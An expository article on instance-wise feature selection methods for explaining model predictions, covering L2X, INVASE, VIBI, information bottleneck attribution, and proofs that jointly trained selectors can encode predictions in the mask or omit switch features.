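# Do instance-wise feature selection methods find the features that drive a model's prediction?

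## What it means for selected features to explain a prediction

Instance-wise feature selection methods explain a machine-learning model's output for one input at a time by selecting a small set of that input's features. A feature is a single item of the input, such as a salary on a loan application, a blood test in a medical record, a word in a review or a pixel in an image. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced the approach under this name and distinguished it from ordinary feature selection, which finds one list of useful features for a whole dataset. A single list works poorly when the relevant features change from case to case. In medicine, for example, the route to a diagnosis can differ between patients (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026, *Hide&Seek*).

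People act on such explanations. A US lender that refuses a loan must send the applicant a notice of the principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes how researchers have proposed explanation algorithms for generating these notices when a machine-learning model makes the decision. A clinician may read an explanation to judge whether a model's diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. In both settings, the explanation helps only if the features it lists are the ones that drove the prediction.

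### Selections, masks and attributions

An input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ has $d$ features. A selection $S$ is a subset of the positions $1$ to $d$, and $x_S$ stands for the values at those positions. A mask records the same choice as a list with a one for each feature kept and a zero for each feature hidden. In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024), for example, the mask [0, 1, 1] applied to the input [a, b, c] leaves b and c. The positions matter as well as the values, because a heart rate above 110 can occur in a healthy patient, while a temperature of 110°F is almost always fatal. Most neural networks need an input of fixed length, so researchers usually fill the hidden positions with a stand-in, such as zero or the feature's average.

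A feature attribution is a different kind of explanation that scores every feature's importance. A toy model could estimate an applicant's probability of default from five features: missed payments, debt, income, loan amount and length of credit history. It returns 0.7 if the applicant has missed payments, otherwise 0.6 if debt is high, and otherwise 0. An applicant with missed payments and high debt gets 0.7. The smallest selection that fixes this output is "missed payments" alone, with the mask (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), because debt doesn't affect the output when the applicant has missed payments.

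Shapley values, a widely used attribution method from game theory, are another way to explain a prediction. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature is added to those already present, taken over every order in which the features can be added. Missed payments add 0.7 when they come before debt and 0.1 when they come after it, for an average of 0.4. Debt adds 0.6 when it comes before missed payments and nothing when it comes after them, for an average of 0.3. The other three features get zero.

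In *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020) obtained the same numbers for a film review scored on the words "nice" and "good", and argued that both answers are correct. A reader cannot tell from the attribution alone whether the model needed both features or only one. The selection does show this, but in the loan example it doesn't show that the model would otherwise have used debt. Researchers often turn an attribution into a selection by keeping the $k$ highest-scoring features. With $k = 2$, the loan explanation would include debt, which the smallest selection omits.

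### The formal goal

The usual aim of instance-wise selection is the smallest $S$ for which

$$p(y \mid x_S) = p(y \mid x).$$

The right-hand side is the probability of each output $y$ given the whole input. The left-hand side is the probability given only the selected values, averaged over the possible values of the hidden features among inputs that share those selected values. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) credits this formulation to *INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019), a method that can select a different number of features for each input. The requirement that $S$ be small is necessary because selecting the whole input always satisfies the equation.

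Some definitions require less than equality. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025) counts a selection as sufficient if the predicted class stays the same with high probability when the hidden features vary. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) uses the model's expected prediction over the hidden features. Even in the toy model, the definition affects which features count as sufficient. Suppose the bank refuses anyone whose estimated probability of default exceeds 0.5. High debt alone guarantees a refusal, since the estimate is then either 0.6 or 0.7, so "debt" and "missed payments" are each sufficient for the decision, but only "missed payments" is sufficient for the estimate of 0.7.

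Exact equality is hard to reach with real data, so researchers measure how far a selection falls short. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as the second becomes a worse substitute for the first:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

Here $p$ is the distribution given the whole input and $q$ is the distribution given the selection. Suppose the toy model's average estimate over all applicants is 0.35, and half of the applicants with high debt have also missed payments. With no features shown, the best estimate for our applicant is 0.35, and the divergence from 0.7 is about 0.37 bits. Showing only debt raises the estimate to 0.65 and reduces the divergence to about 0.008 bits. Showing only missed payments reduces the divergence to zero. Debt therefore very nearly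 passes a test of prediction, although it played no part in producing the 0.7.

Mutual information is the corresponding quantity for a whole population of inputs. It measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X_S; Y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(X_S, Y)}{p(X_S)\,p(Y)}\right].$$

The mutual information between the selected features and the output is zero when they are independent. It is a property of the whole set and cannot always be calculated from each feature's mutual information with the output. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) gives an example with two fair coins, where $Y$ is 1 when they differ and 0 otherwise. Each coin alone has zero mutual information with $Y$, but the pair determines $Y$ and has one bit of mutual information with it. When the same features are selected for every input, the average KL divergence equals $I(X;Y)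 - I(X_S;Y)$, so lowering the divergence is equivalent to raising $I(X_S;Y)$.

### Explaining the data and explaining the model

In the formal goal, $y$ can be either the true label, such as whether a borrower defaulted, or the output of a trained model. With the true label, the selection explains the data by identifying the features that predict the outcome in the world. If $y$ is the model's output, the selection should explain the model, so it should consist of the features on which that output depends. Much of the literature blends the two. Jethani and colleagues allow the distribution in their definition to be either the population or a trained model, and Ellinson and colleagues present their method as a tool for interpreting both labelled data and black-box predictions. Chen, Song and colleagues specifically take $Y$ from the model being explained.

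The two aims can give different answers. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this with health-survey records of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income ratio, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index, and computed Shapley values in two ways. The interventional version breaks the statistical link between the known features and the rest. It gave body mass index no importance, which is right for a model that never receives it. The observational version fills in unknown features with values that are likely given the known ones. It gave body mass index some credit because body mass index correlates with features in the model.

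According to Chen, Janizek and colleagues, each version suits a different use. For loan applicants, they trained a default model on records from a lending site and set up to ten of each applicant's top-ranked features to the average. The predicted odds of default fell much faster under the interventional ranking, so that ranking better identified the features the model relied on. For biology, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response from 40 of those genes. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 when they explained a sparse linear model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. The models were simple and one of the labels was artificial, but the distinction does not depend on the size of the model.

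Even when $y$ is a model's output, the formal goal depends on the data as well as the model, because $p(y \mid x_S)$ averages over hidden features according to how features occur together in the population. For example, if an application form lists both annual and monthly salary and a model uses only the annual figure, the monthly figure still predicts the model's output perfectly. Both figures satisfy the equation equally well, so it can't be used to tell which one the model uses.

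Raskutti and colleagues proved conditions under which the two kinds of relevance agree, so that the features that never change a function's output are the same ones that add no information about $Y$ once all the others are known. This holds if $Y$ is an exact function of the input, the function is regular enough, each feature varies richly when the others are held fixed, and no feature is redundant given the rest. A model's score is an exact function of its input, so the first condition is easy to meet when explaining a model. Redundancy is the likelier obstacle in real records, and the two salary figures are an extreme case of it. The theorem concerns relevance across a population, so it does not guarantee that the selection for any single input is correct.

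### Faithfulness, plausibility and two kinds of sufficiency

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model did on a given input, while plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that confusing the two is dangerous. They gave the example of a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will trust a false account of the model's reasoning. They also proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model must leave something out.

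Researchers agree on the general idea but not on how to measure it. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) found papers that used one term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity. Shanklin and colleagues proved that three common measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. It therefore helps to separate two narrower properties.

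A selection has predictive sufficiency if the output can be predicted from it as well as from the whole input. It has explanatory sufficiency (a working label, not a standard term) if it contains the features that account for why the model gave this output, including any that determined which other features mattered. The monthly salary figure has predictive but not explanatory sufficiency. The whole input trivially has both, so either property is informative only for reasonably small selections.

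A medical example from Jethani and colleagues shows why the last part of the definition matters. In predicting the risk of death for patients with chest pain, cardiac imaging is the relevant evidence if the level of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal. If the level is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. Troponin is therefore a switch feature, meaning that the range its value falls in determines which other features matter. An explanation that shows only the cardiac image omits the reason that image mattered. It may still support an accurate prediction, because the choice of image can reveal the troponin result, an effect known as encoding.

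### Ground truth and error rates

Checking a selection requires a reference answer, called a ground-truth explanation, which researchers obtain in three ways. The first is to write the program that generates the data. In one test by Ellinson and colleagues, the label depends on features 1 and 2 when feature 11 is negative and on features 3 to 6 otherwise, so the correct selection is {1, 2, 11} in the first case and {3, 4, 5, 6, 11} in the second. This reference is exact for the data, but a model trained on those data may depend on different features.

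Researchers can also build a model so that they know which features produce its predictions, as Camburu and colleagues did with hand-written rules for scoring reviews. They can then check a method's selections against the features the model itself uses, though more than one set may be correct. For the text "Tastes good, refreshing", one of their models gives taste a score of 0.6, and "Tastes" with either "good" or "refreshing" is enough to produce that score. Comparing a method's selection with only one of these pairs would wrongly penalize it for choosing the other.

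The remaining source is human annotation. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) assembled seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. Agreement with these marks measures plausibility but does not establish that a model relied on the same passages.

Two rates summarise a method's errors against a reference set. The true positive rate is the share of relevant features that the method selects, and the false discovery rate is the share of selected features that are irrelevant. Suppose a different five-feature loan model has three relevant features (missed payments, debt and income) and two irrelevant ones (loan amount and credit history).

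| Selected features | True positive rate | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 1 of 3 (33%) | 0 of 1 (0%) |
| Missed payments, debt | 2 of 3 (67%) | 0 of 2 (0%) |
| Missed payments, loan amount | 1 of 3 (33%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| All five | 3 of 3 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

Either rate is easy to optimize alone. Selecting every feature guarantees a perfect true positive rate, and selecting a single clearly relevant feature keeps the false discovery rate at zero. A method that must return a fixed number of features may have to include irrelevant ones. If it returns five when only three are relevant, its false discovery rate is at least 40%. How much each error matters depends on the use. Subhash and colleagues note that a loan applicant who acts on an irrelevant feature gains nothing, while a scientist looking for new leads may prefer a few false ones to a missed discovery.

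Both rates count every feature equally. If income in this model were a switch feature that determined whether debt mattered, a method that always left out income would still score 67% and 0%, the same as a method that left out debt.

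## How selection methods are trained, from mutual information to the information bottleneck

Searching every possible selection is rarely feasible. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 words from a 100-word review, and the formal goal requires the distribution of the output given each one. Researchers therefore train two neural networks. A selector takes the whole input and chooses features, and a predictor predicts the output from those features. The first methods differ mainly in how they limit the selection and how they train the selector to make yes-or-no choices.

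### A fixed number of features

L2X is the method that Chen, Song and colleagues introduced in *Learning to Explain*. The user supplies a trained model and a number $k$. The selector $\mathcal{E}$ then learns to choose $k$ features for each input, so that together they carry as much information as possible about the model's output $Y$:

$$\max_{\mathcal{E}} I(X_S; Y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad S \sim \mathcal{E}(X),\ |S| = k.$$

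Chen, Song and colleagues proved that, for each input $x$, the best selector picks the subset with the lowest expected value of $-\log p(Y \mid x_S)$. In coding terms, this subset allows the shortest average message for reporting the model's output to someone who already knows the selected values.

The distribution $p(Y \mid x_S)$ is usually unknown, so L2X puts a predictor $q$ in its place. The mutual information equals $\mathbb{E}[\log p(Y \mid X_S)]$ plus a constant, and for any predictor

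$$\mathbb{E}[\log p(Y \mid X_S)] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}[\log q(Y \mid X_S)].$$

The right-hand side is called a variational lower bound. The gap between the two sides is the average KL divergence from the true distribution to the predictor's, so it is zero only when the two distributions match. Training raises the bound by improving the selector and the predictor together. A low value can mean that the selected features are uninformative or that the predictor is weak.

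In principle, each subset needs its own predictor. L2X uses a single network for all of them and writes zeros in the hidden positions.

The remaining difficulty is the choice of features itself. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments in whichever direction lowers the loss. A feature that is either in or out has no small adjustment to make. L2X gets round this with the Gumbel-Softmax trick, which replaces the hard choice with a soft one during training. The selector gives each feature $i$ a probability $p_i$. The method adds random noise $G_i$ from a Gumbel distribution to $\log p_i$, then converts the totals into weights that sum to one:

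$$C_i = \frac{\exp\{(\log p_i + G_i)/\tau\}}{\sum_{j} \exp\{(\log p_j + G_j)/\tau\}}.$$

Suppose three features have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and receive noise values of 0.2, 1.1 and −0.4. Adding the noise to the log probabilities gives the second feature the largest total. With the temperature $\tau$ at 1, the weights are 0.43, 0.53 and 0.04. At 0.1, the value that Chen, Song and colleagues used, they are 0.11, 0.89 and almost zero, which is much closer to selecting only the second feature. Because the weights change smoothly with the probabilities, gradients can flow from the predictor back to the selector.

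To choose $k$ features, L2X draws $k$ such sets of weights and keeps the largest weight that each feature receives. Two draws may favour the same feature, so a training mask can contain fewer than $k$ strong weights. The predictor receives the input multiplied by this soft mask $V$, and both networks train on

$$\max\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_y p(y \mid X)\, \log q(y \mid V \odot X)\right],$$

where $\odot$ multiplies each feature by its own weight. The target $p(y \mid X)$ comes from the model under explanation, so the procedure needs inputs but no true labels. After training, L2X drops the noise and returns the $k$ features with the highest scores, which takes one pass through the selector.

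### A price for each feature

The same $k$ applies to every input in L2X, even though some predictions depend on one feature and others on many. INVASE, from Yoon and colleagues, removes the fixed number and charges for each selected feature instead. Its selector minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(Y \mid x)\,\|\,p(Y \mid x_S)\big) + \lambda\,|S(x)|\Big],$$

where $|S(x)|$ is the number of features selected for input $x$ and $\lambda$ is the price of each one.

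The toy loan model shows how the penalty on features works. We keep the earlier figures for its applicants and also assume that half of them have high debt and that each selected feature adds a penalty of 0.05 bits. The table gives the total loss for each selection, with the lowest in each row in bold.

| Applicant (model's estimate) | No features | Missed payments only | Debt only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
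| Missed payments, high debt (0.7) | 0.37 | **0.05** | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| No missed payments, high debt (0.6) | 0.19 | 0.57 | **0.06** | 0.10 |
| No missed payments, low debt (0) | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.12 | **0.10** |

The best selection has one feature for the first two applicants and two for the third. For the second applicant, it is debt alone, even though the model uses debt only when the payment record shows no missed payments. Adding the payment record would reduce the error by about 0.008 bits, which is less than the 0.05 penalty for adding a feature. If the penalty were below 0.008 bits, the best selection would include both features. The choice of $\lambda$ can therefore determine whether an explanation includes a switch feature.

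These costs assume that the probabilities are known. INVASE has to estimate them, and it does so with three networks. The selector gives each feature a probability, and the method samples a mask by flipping a weighted coin for each feature. A predictor guesses the output from the masked input, and it also receives the mask itself. A baseline network guesses the output from the full input. For a true label $y$, the estimated divergence is the difference between their losses:

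$$\hat{l}(x, s) = -\log q_{\text{pred}}(y \mid x_s, s) + \log q_{\text{base}}(y \mid x).$$

Masks made by coin flips block the gradient from the predictor, as *Is Interpretable Machine Learning Effective at Feature Selection for Neural Learning-to-Rank?* (2024) explains, so the loss difference serves as the training signal for the selector. This is an actor–critic scheme, a technique from reinforcement learning in which one network acts and another scores its actions. Here the selector is the actor and the predictor is the critic. If $\pi_\theta(s \mid x)$ is the probability that the selector draws mask $s$, the gradient for its parameters $\theta$ is

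$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\big(\hat{l}(x,s) + \lambda |s|\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(s \mid x)\Big].$$

Training makes masks with a high loss less likely and masks with a low loss more likely. INVASE subtracts the baseline's loss to reduce the variance of the gradient estimate, as *Toward Causal-Aware RL* (2022) notes. This leaves the average gradient unchanged because the baseline's loss is the same whichever mask the selector draws. Learning from sampled masks is still slow, and Ellinson and colleagues give training time as INVASE's main practical drawback.

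In this formulation, $y$ comes from labelled data, so a user who wants INVASE to explain a model has to replace the labels with that model's outputs.

### The information bottleneck

A price per feature treats all features as equally large. The information bottleneck offers a more general way to limit an explanation. The principle, which Tishby and colleagues proposed around 2000, is to find a compressed representation $Z$ of the input that keeps as much information as possible about the output and as little as possible about the input:

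$$\max\ I(Z; Y) - \beta\, I(Z; X).$$

The weight $\beta$ sets the trade-off between the two aims. Earlier solutions worked only for discrete or Gaussian data. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (2016) derived a bound that neural networks can optimise by gradient descent, so the method could be used on data such as images. But the representation in that work is a vector of numbers with no direct meaning to a reader, so it cannot serve as an explanation.

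Bang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining A Black-box By Using A Deep Variational Information Bottleneck Approach*, made the representation readable by restricting it to a masked copy of the input. Their method, VIBI, has two networks. The explainer is the selector, and it chooses $k$ chunks of the input, such as words, sentences or small patches of an image. The approximator is the predictor, and it tries to reproduce the black-box model's output from those chunks. With $z$ for the mask and $t = x \odot z$ for the masked input, the aim is

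$$\max\ I(t; y) - \beta\, I(x; t).$$

Neither term can be computed directly, so VIBI bounds both. The bound on the first has the same form as in L2X:

$$I(t; y) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}[\log q(y \mid t)] + \text{constant}.$$

For the second, Bang and colleagues moved from the masked input to the mask:

$$I(x; t) \;\leq\; I(x; z) + H(x) \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z \mid x)\,\|\,r(z)\big)\Big] + H(x).$$

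The prior $r(z)$ is a distribution over masks that is the same for every input, and the entropy $H(x)$ is the total information in the input. $H(x)$ does not depend on the networks, so the training penalty includes only the KL divergence.

After this step, the penalty reduces how much the mask depends on the input, but not necessarily how much information the masked input carries. For discrete inputs such as text, $I(x; t)$ can never exceed $H(x)$, because a masked text cannot carry more information about the original than the original contains. The bound is never tighter than this limit, so lowering the KL divergence does not guarantee a lower $I(x; t)$.

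Bang and colleagues compare two explanations of a film review, "great, great" and "great, thought provoking". The selections are equally sparse, but the first is more redundant in a review that often repeats "great", and they argue that a penalty on mutual information would favour the second. However, the KL term in the trained objective depends only on the probability of selecting each position, so two masks with the same probabilities get the same penalty, whichever words they reveal. Any preference for the second explanation therefore has to come from the prediction term.

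With $\beta = 0$, the objective reduces to that of L2X. As $\beta$ rises, the explainer's probabilities move toward the prior, and at very high values the selection barely depends on the input. The explainer selects $k$ chunks at every value of $\beta$. Bang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 100 and chose among them by how well the approximator reproduced the black box.

Bang and colleagues also measured a side effect of soft masks. During training, the unselected chunks keep small non-zero weights, so the approximator can still use some information from them. On images of handwritten digits, with four patches of 4 × 4 pixels selected, L2X's predictor matched the classifier's answer 95.3% of the time with soft masks, but only 65.0% with hard masks, which set the other patches to exactly zero. VIBI's approximator fell less, from 94.8% to 77.5%, and VIBI did better than L2X under hard masks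 in nine of ten settings across digits and film reviews. These results are the best of three runs for each method. Some of the drop may occur because the predictors were trained on soft masks rather than on inputs with exact zeros. Either way, high accuracy during training doesn't establish that the selected features alone support the prediction.

### A target share of the text

A penalty on the number of features always favours a shorter selection, and it can be difficult to tune. Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, used the bottleneck's prior to set a target length instead. Their selector reads a document and gives each sentence $j$ a probability $\theta_j$ of inclusion. The prior gives every sentence the same probability $\pi$, and the two networks minimise

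$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(y \mid m \odot x)\big] + \beta \sum_j \mathrm{KL}\big(p(m_j \mid x)\,\|\,r(m_j)\big),$$

where $m_j$ is one if the selector keeps sentence $j$. If people typically mark 10% of a document as the evidence for an answer, a user can set $\pi$ to 0.1. A sentence with $\theta_j = 0.1$ then adds nothing to the penalty. Certain exclusion adds 0.15 bits, a probability of one half adds 0.74 bits, and certain inclusion adds 3.3 bits. Including a sentence is therefore expensive unless it improves the prediction, but the penalty gives no reason to push probabilities below 0.1.

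Paranjape and colleagues also identified a weakness in the objective. A mask that keeps every sentence is independent of the input, because it is the same for all documents, but it removes nothing. Such a mask would incur little penalty if the prior $\pi$ were near one, so they kept $\pi$ below one half. At test time, they selected the top-scoring fraction $\pi$ of the sentences.

They compared this sparse prior with two alternatives on tasks from the ERASER collection. One penalised the number of sentences selected, and the other applied that penalty only while the selection was above the target length. On film reviews, the task score was 84.0 with the sparse prior, 78.6 with the plain penalty and 81.8 with the penalty that had a target. A model that read the full text scored 91.0. On fact checking, the scores in the same order were 84.7, 83.1, 83.3 and 89.5. Having a target length accounted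 for more than half of the sparse prior's gain over the plain penalty on film reviews, but for very little of it on fact checking.

Unlike L2X and VIBI, this method does not explain a separate black box. The predictor is itself the model being explained, and it learns from the true labels. It receives only the selected sentences, plus the question if the task has one, so Paranjape and colleagues describe its predictions as faithful to the selection by design. The selector still reads the entire document before it chooses, so the selection may leave out the reason for choosing a sentence if that reason lies elsewhere in the text.

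### Noise inside the network

Another group of bottleneck methods leaves the input whole and restricts what passes through a hidden layer of the model. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, developed this approach, called information bottleneck attribution, for image classifiers. They keep the trained network's parameters fixed and mix noise into its activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. If $R$ is the original activation at some position, the next layer receives

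$$Z = \lambda R + (1 - \lambda)\,\varepsilon,$$

where the noise $\varepsilon$ has the same mean and variance as $R$ normally has. The weight $\lambda$ varies by position. At $\lambda = 1$ the activation passes unchanged, and at $\lambda = 0$ only noise passes. Matching the mean and variance keeps the replacement values within the range that later layers usually receive, although the mixture need not have exactly the same statistics as the original.

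The exact information in $Z$ about $R$ is intractable, so the method uses an upper bound. It measures the KL divergence between the distribution of $Z$ for this image and a normal distribution with the usual mean and variance. For an activation $r$ standard deviations from its mean, this comes to

$$-\ln(1-\lambda) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-\lambda)^2 + \lambda^2 r^2 - 1\big],$$

which division by $\ln 2$ converts to bits. At $\lambda = 0.5$, an activation one standard deviation from the mean costs 0.64 bits, while one three standard deviations away costs 2.1 bits. Here, then, the price depends on the content of the representation as well as on the mask. The method minimises

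$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_I,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the classification loss for the target class and $\mathcal{L}_I$ is the total information cost.

Schulz and colleagues offered two ways to find the weights. The per-sample version fits them separately for each image. It starts with almost no noise and adjusts the weights ten times, using ten copies of the image with different noise. The readout version trains a second network on the whole training set to predict the weights, so a new image needs no fitting. This second network is the closest counterpart to a selector. Both versions sum the information at each location and enlarge the result to the size of the image, giving a heatmap in bits. In one example image, monkeys' faces received up to 3 bits per pixel and a nearby tree received almost none.

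Because the bound never underestimates the information, a region with a score of zero is unnecessary for the prediction. However, Schulz and colleagues state that the network might still use information from such a region when no noise is added. They also note that when an image contains several copies of an object, the per-sample version may discard some of the redundant evidence. A low score therefore means that the network can do without a region, but it doesn't show that the region played no part in the prediction.

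The classification loss also makes the prediction differ from the original one. After fitting, the network usually gives the target class a probability close to 1, and Schulz and colleagues take this as a sign that the noise removed only evidence against that class. If the network was originally less certain, the heatmap shows features that are enough to support the class, but may leave out those that lowered its probability.

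*Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (Wang, Rudner and Wilson, 2023) extends the approach to CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and text. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and each turns its input into a vector called an embedding. There is often no class label, so the method uses the other half of the pair as the target. For an image, it adds noise to a hidden layer of the image encoder while keeping the image's embedding close to the caption's. It treats text the same way, with the image as the target.

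This target assumes that the caption describes the image. Huang, Liu and Jiao (2026), in *TIB*, showed that when a dataset mixes matched and mismatched pairs, the information term also rewards fitting accidental correlations in the mismatched ones. The method can then produce a confident heatmap for a caption unrelated to the image. Their version estimates how reliable each pair is and gives unreliable pairs less weight, which suppresses the heatmap when the pair doesn't match. *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability* (2025) addresses the instability caused by the trade-off weight $\beta$ by removing it. The method gradually closes the bottleneck from fully open to fully closed and divides the resulting loss of information among the hidden dimensions.

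The methods share a vocabulary of compression but apply it to different objects:

| Method | What training compresses | What sets the amount |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | Nothing beyond the fixed size of the selection | $k$ |
| INVASE | The mask, through its number of features | $\lambda$ |
| VIBI | The masked input in the stated aim, the mask in the trained penalty | $k$ and $\beta$ |
| Sparse prior | The mask, toward a target share of the text | $\pi$ and $\beta$ |
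| Information bottleneck attribution | A hidden layer | $\beta$ |
| Image–text extension | A hidden layer in each encoder | A separate $\beta$ for each encoder |

### Methods that score features without a selector

LIME, SHAP and gradient methods are common baselines that don't require a trained selector. Gradient methods calculate how much the output would change with a tiny change in each feature. They are fast but need access to the model's internals or an approximation of them, and they fail where the output is locally flat. The toy loan model's output changes in steps, for example, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. LIME creates variations of the input, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple linear model whose coefficients serve as the scores. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which Kernel SHAP does using a sample of feature subsets. According to Chen, Song and colleagues,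 LIME and Kernel SHAP need thousands of model evaluations for each explanation, whereas L2X does most of its computation once, in training.

These methods also express the explanation as a sum of separate contributions, while a selector evaluates a set of features as a whole. However, *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) places LIME, SHAP, L2X and INVASE in a single family of 26 methods that simulate removing features. In this framework, the methods differ in how they remove features, which aspect of the model's behaviour they measure, and how they summarise the result. LIME and SHAP give each feature a score, while L2X and INVASE return a subset with a high value.

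### What the training rewards

Although L2X starts from mutual information and INVASE from KL divergence, both lead to the same prediction loss. Ellinson and colleagues set out the step for KL divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(Y \mid X)\,\|\,p(Y \mid X_S)\big)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(Y \mid X)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(Y \mid X_S)\big].$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the selection, so minimising the divergence means minimising the second term, the expected loss of a predictor that sees only the selected features. L2X maximises the negative of that loss. VIBI and the sparse prior add a penalty on the mask, and information bottleneck attribution adds one on the hidden layer. All these objectives reward predicting the output from the information that the mask or bottleneck lets through, but none has a term comparing the selection with the features the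 model used.

The methods differ in which network makes the prediction. L2X, INVASE and VIBI train a new predictor, so in the example of annual and monthly salary, their loss does not favor the annual figure, which the model uses, over the monthly one. Information bottleneck attribution runs the original network. If it adds noise at a layer where the two figures are still separate, blocking the annual figure changes the output but blocking the monthly one does not. This ties the explanation more closely to the model, though it can still omit redundant evidence that the model uses.

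Training the selector and predictor together creates another way to lower the loss. In the table of loan costs, the best selection shows debt alone only for applicants with high debt and no missed payments. A jointly trained predictor can learn to return exactly 0.6 whenever debt appears by itself, inferring the content of the payment record from its absence. REAL-X, from Jethani and colleagues, and Hide&Seek, from Ellinson and colleagues, change the training to prevent this.

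## Proofs that accurate selections can omit the features that matter, and methods built in reply

When a selector and a predictor train together, the selector can encode the prediction in its choice of features. Jethani and colleagues proved that the training objective behind L2X and INVASE rewards this.

### Signalling the answer through the mask

The first lemma concerns classification without noise, where the input fully determines the class. If there are at least as many features as classes and the penalty rises with every selected feature, the best joint solution selects at most one feature for any input.

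The proof relies on the fact that a mask that keeps exactly one of $d$ features can take $d$ forms, so it can encode up to $d$ classes. The selector works out the class and keeps the feature assigned to it, and the predictor looks up the class from that feature's position, ignoring its value. No other solution can predict better, and any solution that selects more features incurs a larger penalty. The proof assumes that the predictor can tell hidden features from selected ones, as it can when a special symbol fills the hidden positions.

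A companion lemma extends the idea to uncertain outputs. Each mask can stand for a different set of class probabilities, and the number of masks with at most $j$ features is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{j} \binom{d}{i}.$$

A 784-pixel image has 307,721 possible masks that select at most two pixels. The choice of mask can therefore encode more than 300,000 different predictions without using any pixel's value.

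The toy loan model has five features and only three possible estimates, so a selector can easily encode the estimate in its choice of features. It could show nothing when the estimate is 0, the loan amount when it is 0.6, and the length of credit history when it is 0.7. A predictor trained alongside it would return every estimate exactly, although the loan model uses neither feature. With the earlier penalty of 0.05 bits per feature, the total losses for the three applicants in the loan table would be 0.05, 0.05 and 0 bits, compared with lowest losses of 0.05, 0.06 and 0.10 bits without such a code.

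Trained networks do find such codes. When Jethani and colleagues ran L2X on images of handwritten digits with a limit of one pixel, its predictor identified 96.0% of the digits. They also built a jointly trained comparison method that selected few or no pixels for the digits 1 and 7. But on the same images, INVASE selected much the same pixels for every digit, which Jethani and colleagues attributed to poor optimisation. The lemma describes the best solution to the training problem, which a network may not reach.

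### Leaving out the switch

The second lemma concerns switch features, which determine which other features the output depends on. It applies when the output follows a decision tree whose leaves each use a different set of features. In one example from the paper, the output depends on features 1 to 8 if feature 11 is zero or more, and on features 4 to 10 otherwise. The selector can show the predictor only the active leaf's set, and the predictor can identify the leaf from that set and apply its rule. Adding feature 11 would increase the penalty without changing the prediction, so the preferred solution omits it for every input.

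L2X has no penalty per feature, but its objective also favors omitting the switch feature when the user sets $k$ to the smallest number that allows the best prediction. With a larger $k$, using one of the extra places for the switch feature neither raises nor lowers the objective.

This lemma requires a different set of features at each leaf, and the first lemma limits the number of classes. Ellinson and colleagues proved a result that needs neither condition and also covers numerical outputs. Their example is a café whose profit depends on temperature and drink sales. Below 20°C, profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate. At 20°C or above, it depends on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea. Temperature affects profit every day, but only through whether it is below 20°C.

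Suppose the method writes a zero wherever it hides a feature. A measured temperature is almost never exactly zero, so the two networks can learn to use zero as a code for warm weather. The selector still shows the temperature on cold days but hides it on warm days, and the predictor treats the resulting zero as "at least 20°C". The predictions stay as accurate as before, but the explanations for warm days no longer include temperature.

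The general proof follows the same steps. It divides the range of the switch feature into cells, such that the output depends only on which cell the value falls in. The intended solution selects the switch feature for every input. The proof modifies this solution so that the selector hides the feature whenever its value falls in one chosen cell, and the predictor treats a hidden value as belonging to that cell. The prediction error stays the same for every input, but the penalty falls by $\lambda$ for inputs in the chosen cell, so the intended solution cannot minimise the training loss.

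Any cell can play this role, including the most probable one, so a selector can omit the switch feature at least as often as the most probable cell occurs, without losing accuracy. With two equally likely cells, that is 50% of the time. If 70% of the café's days were cold, the selector could omit the temperature on 70% of days.

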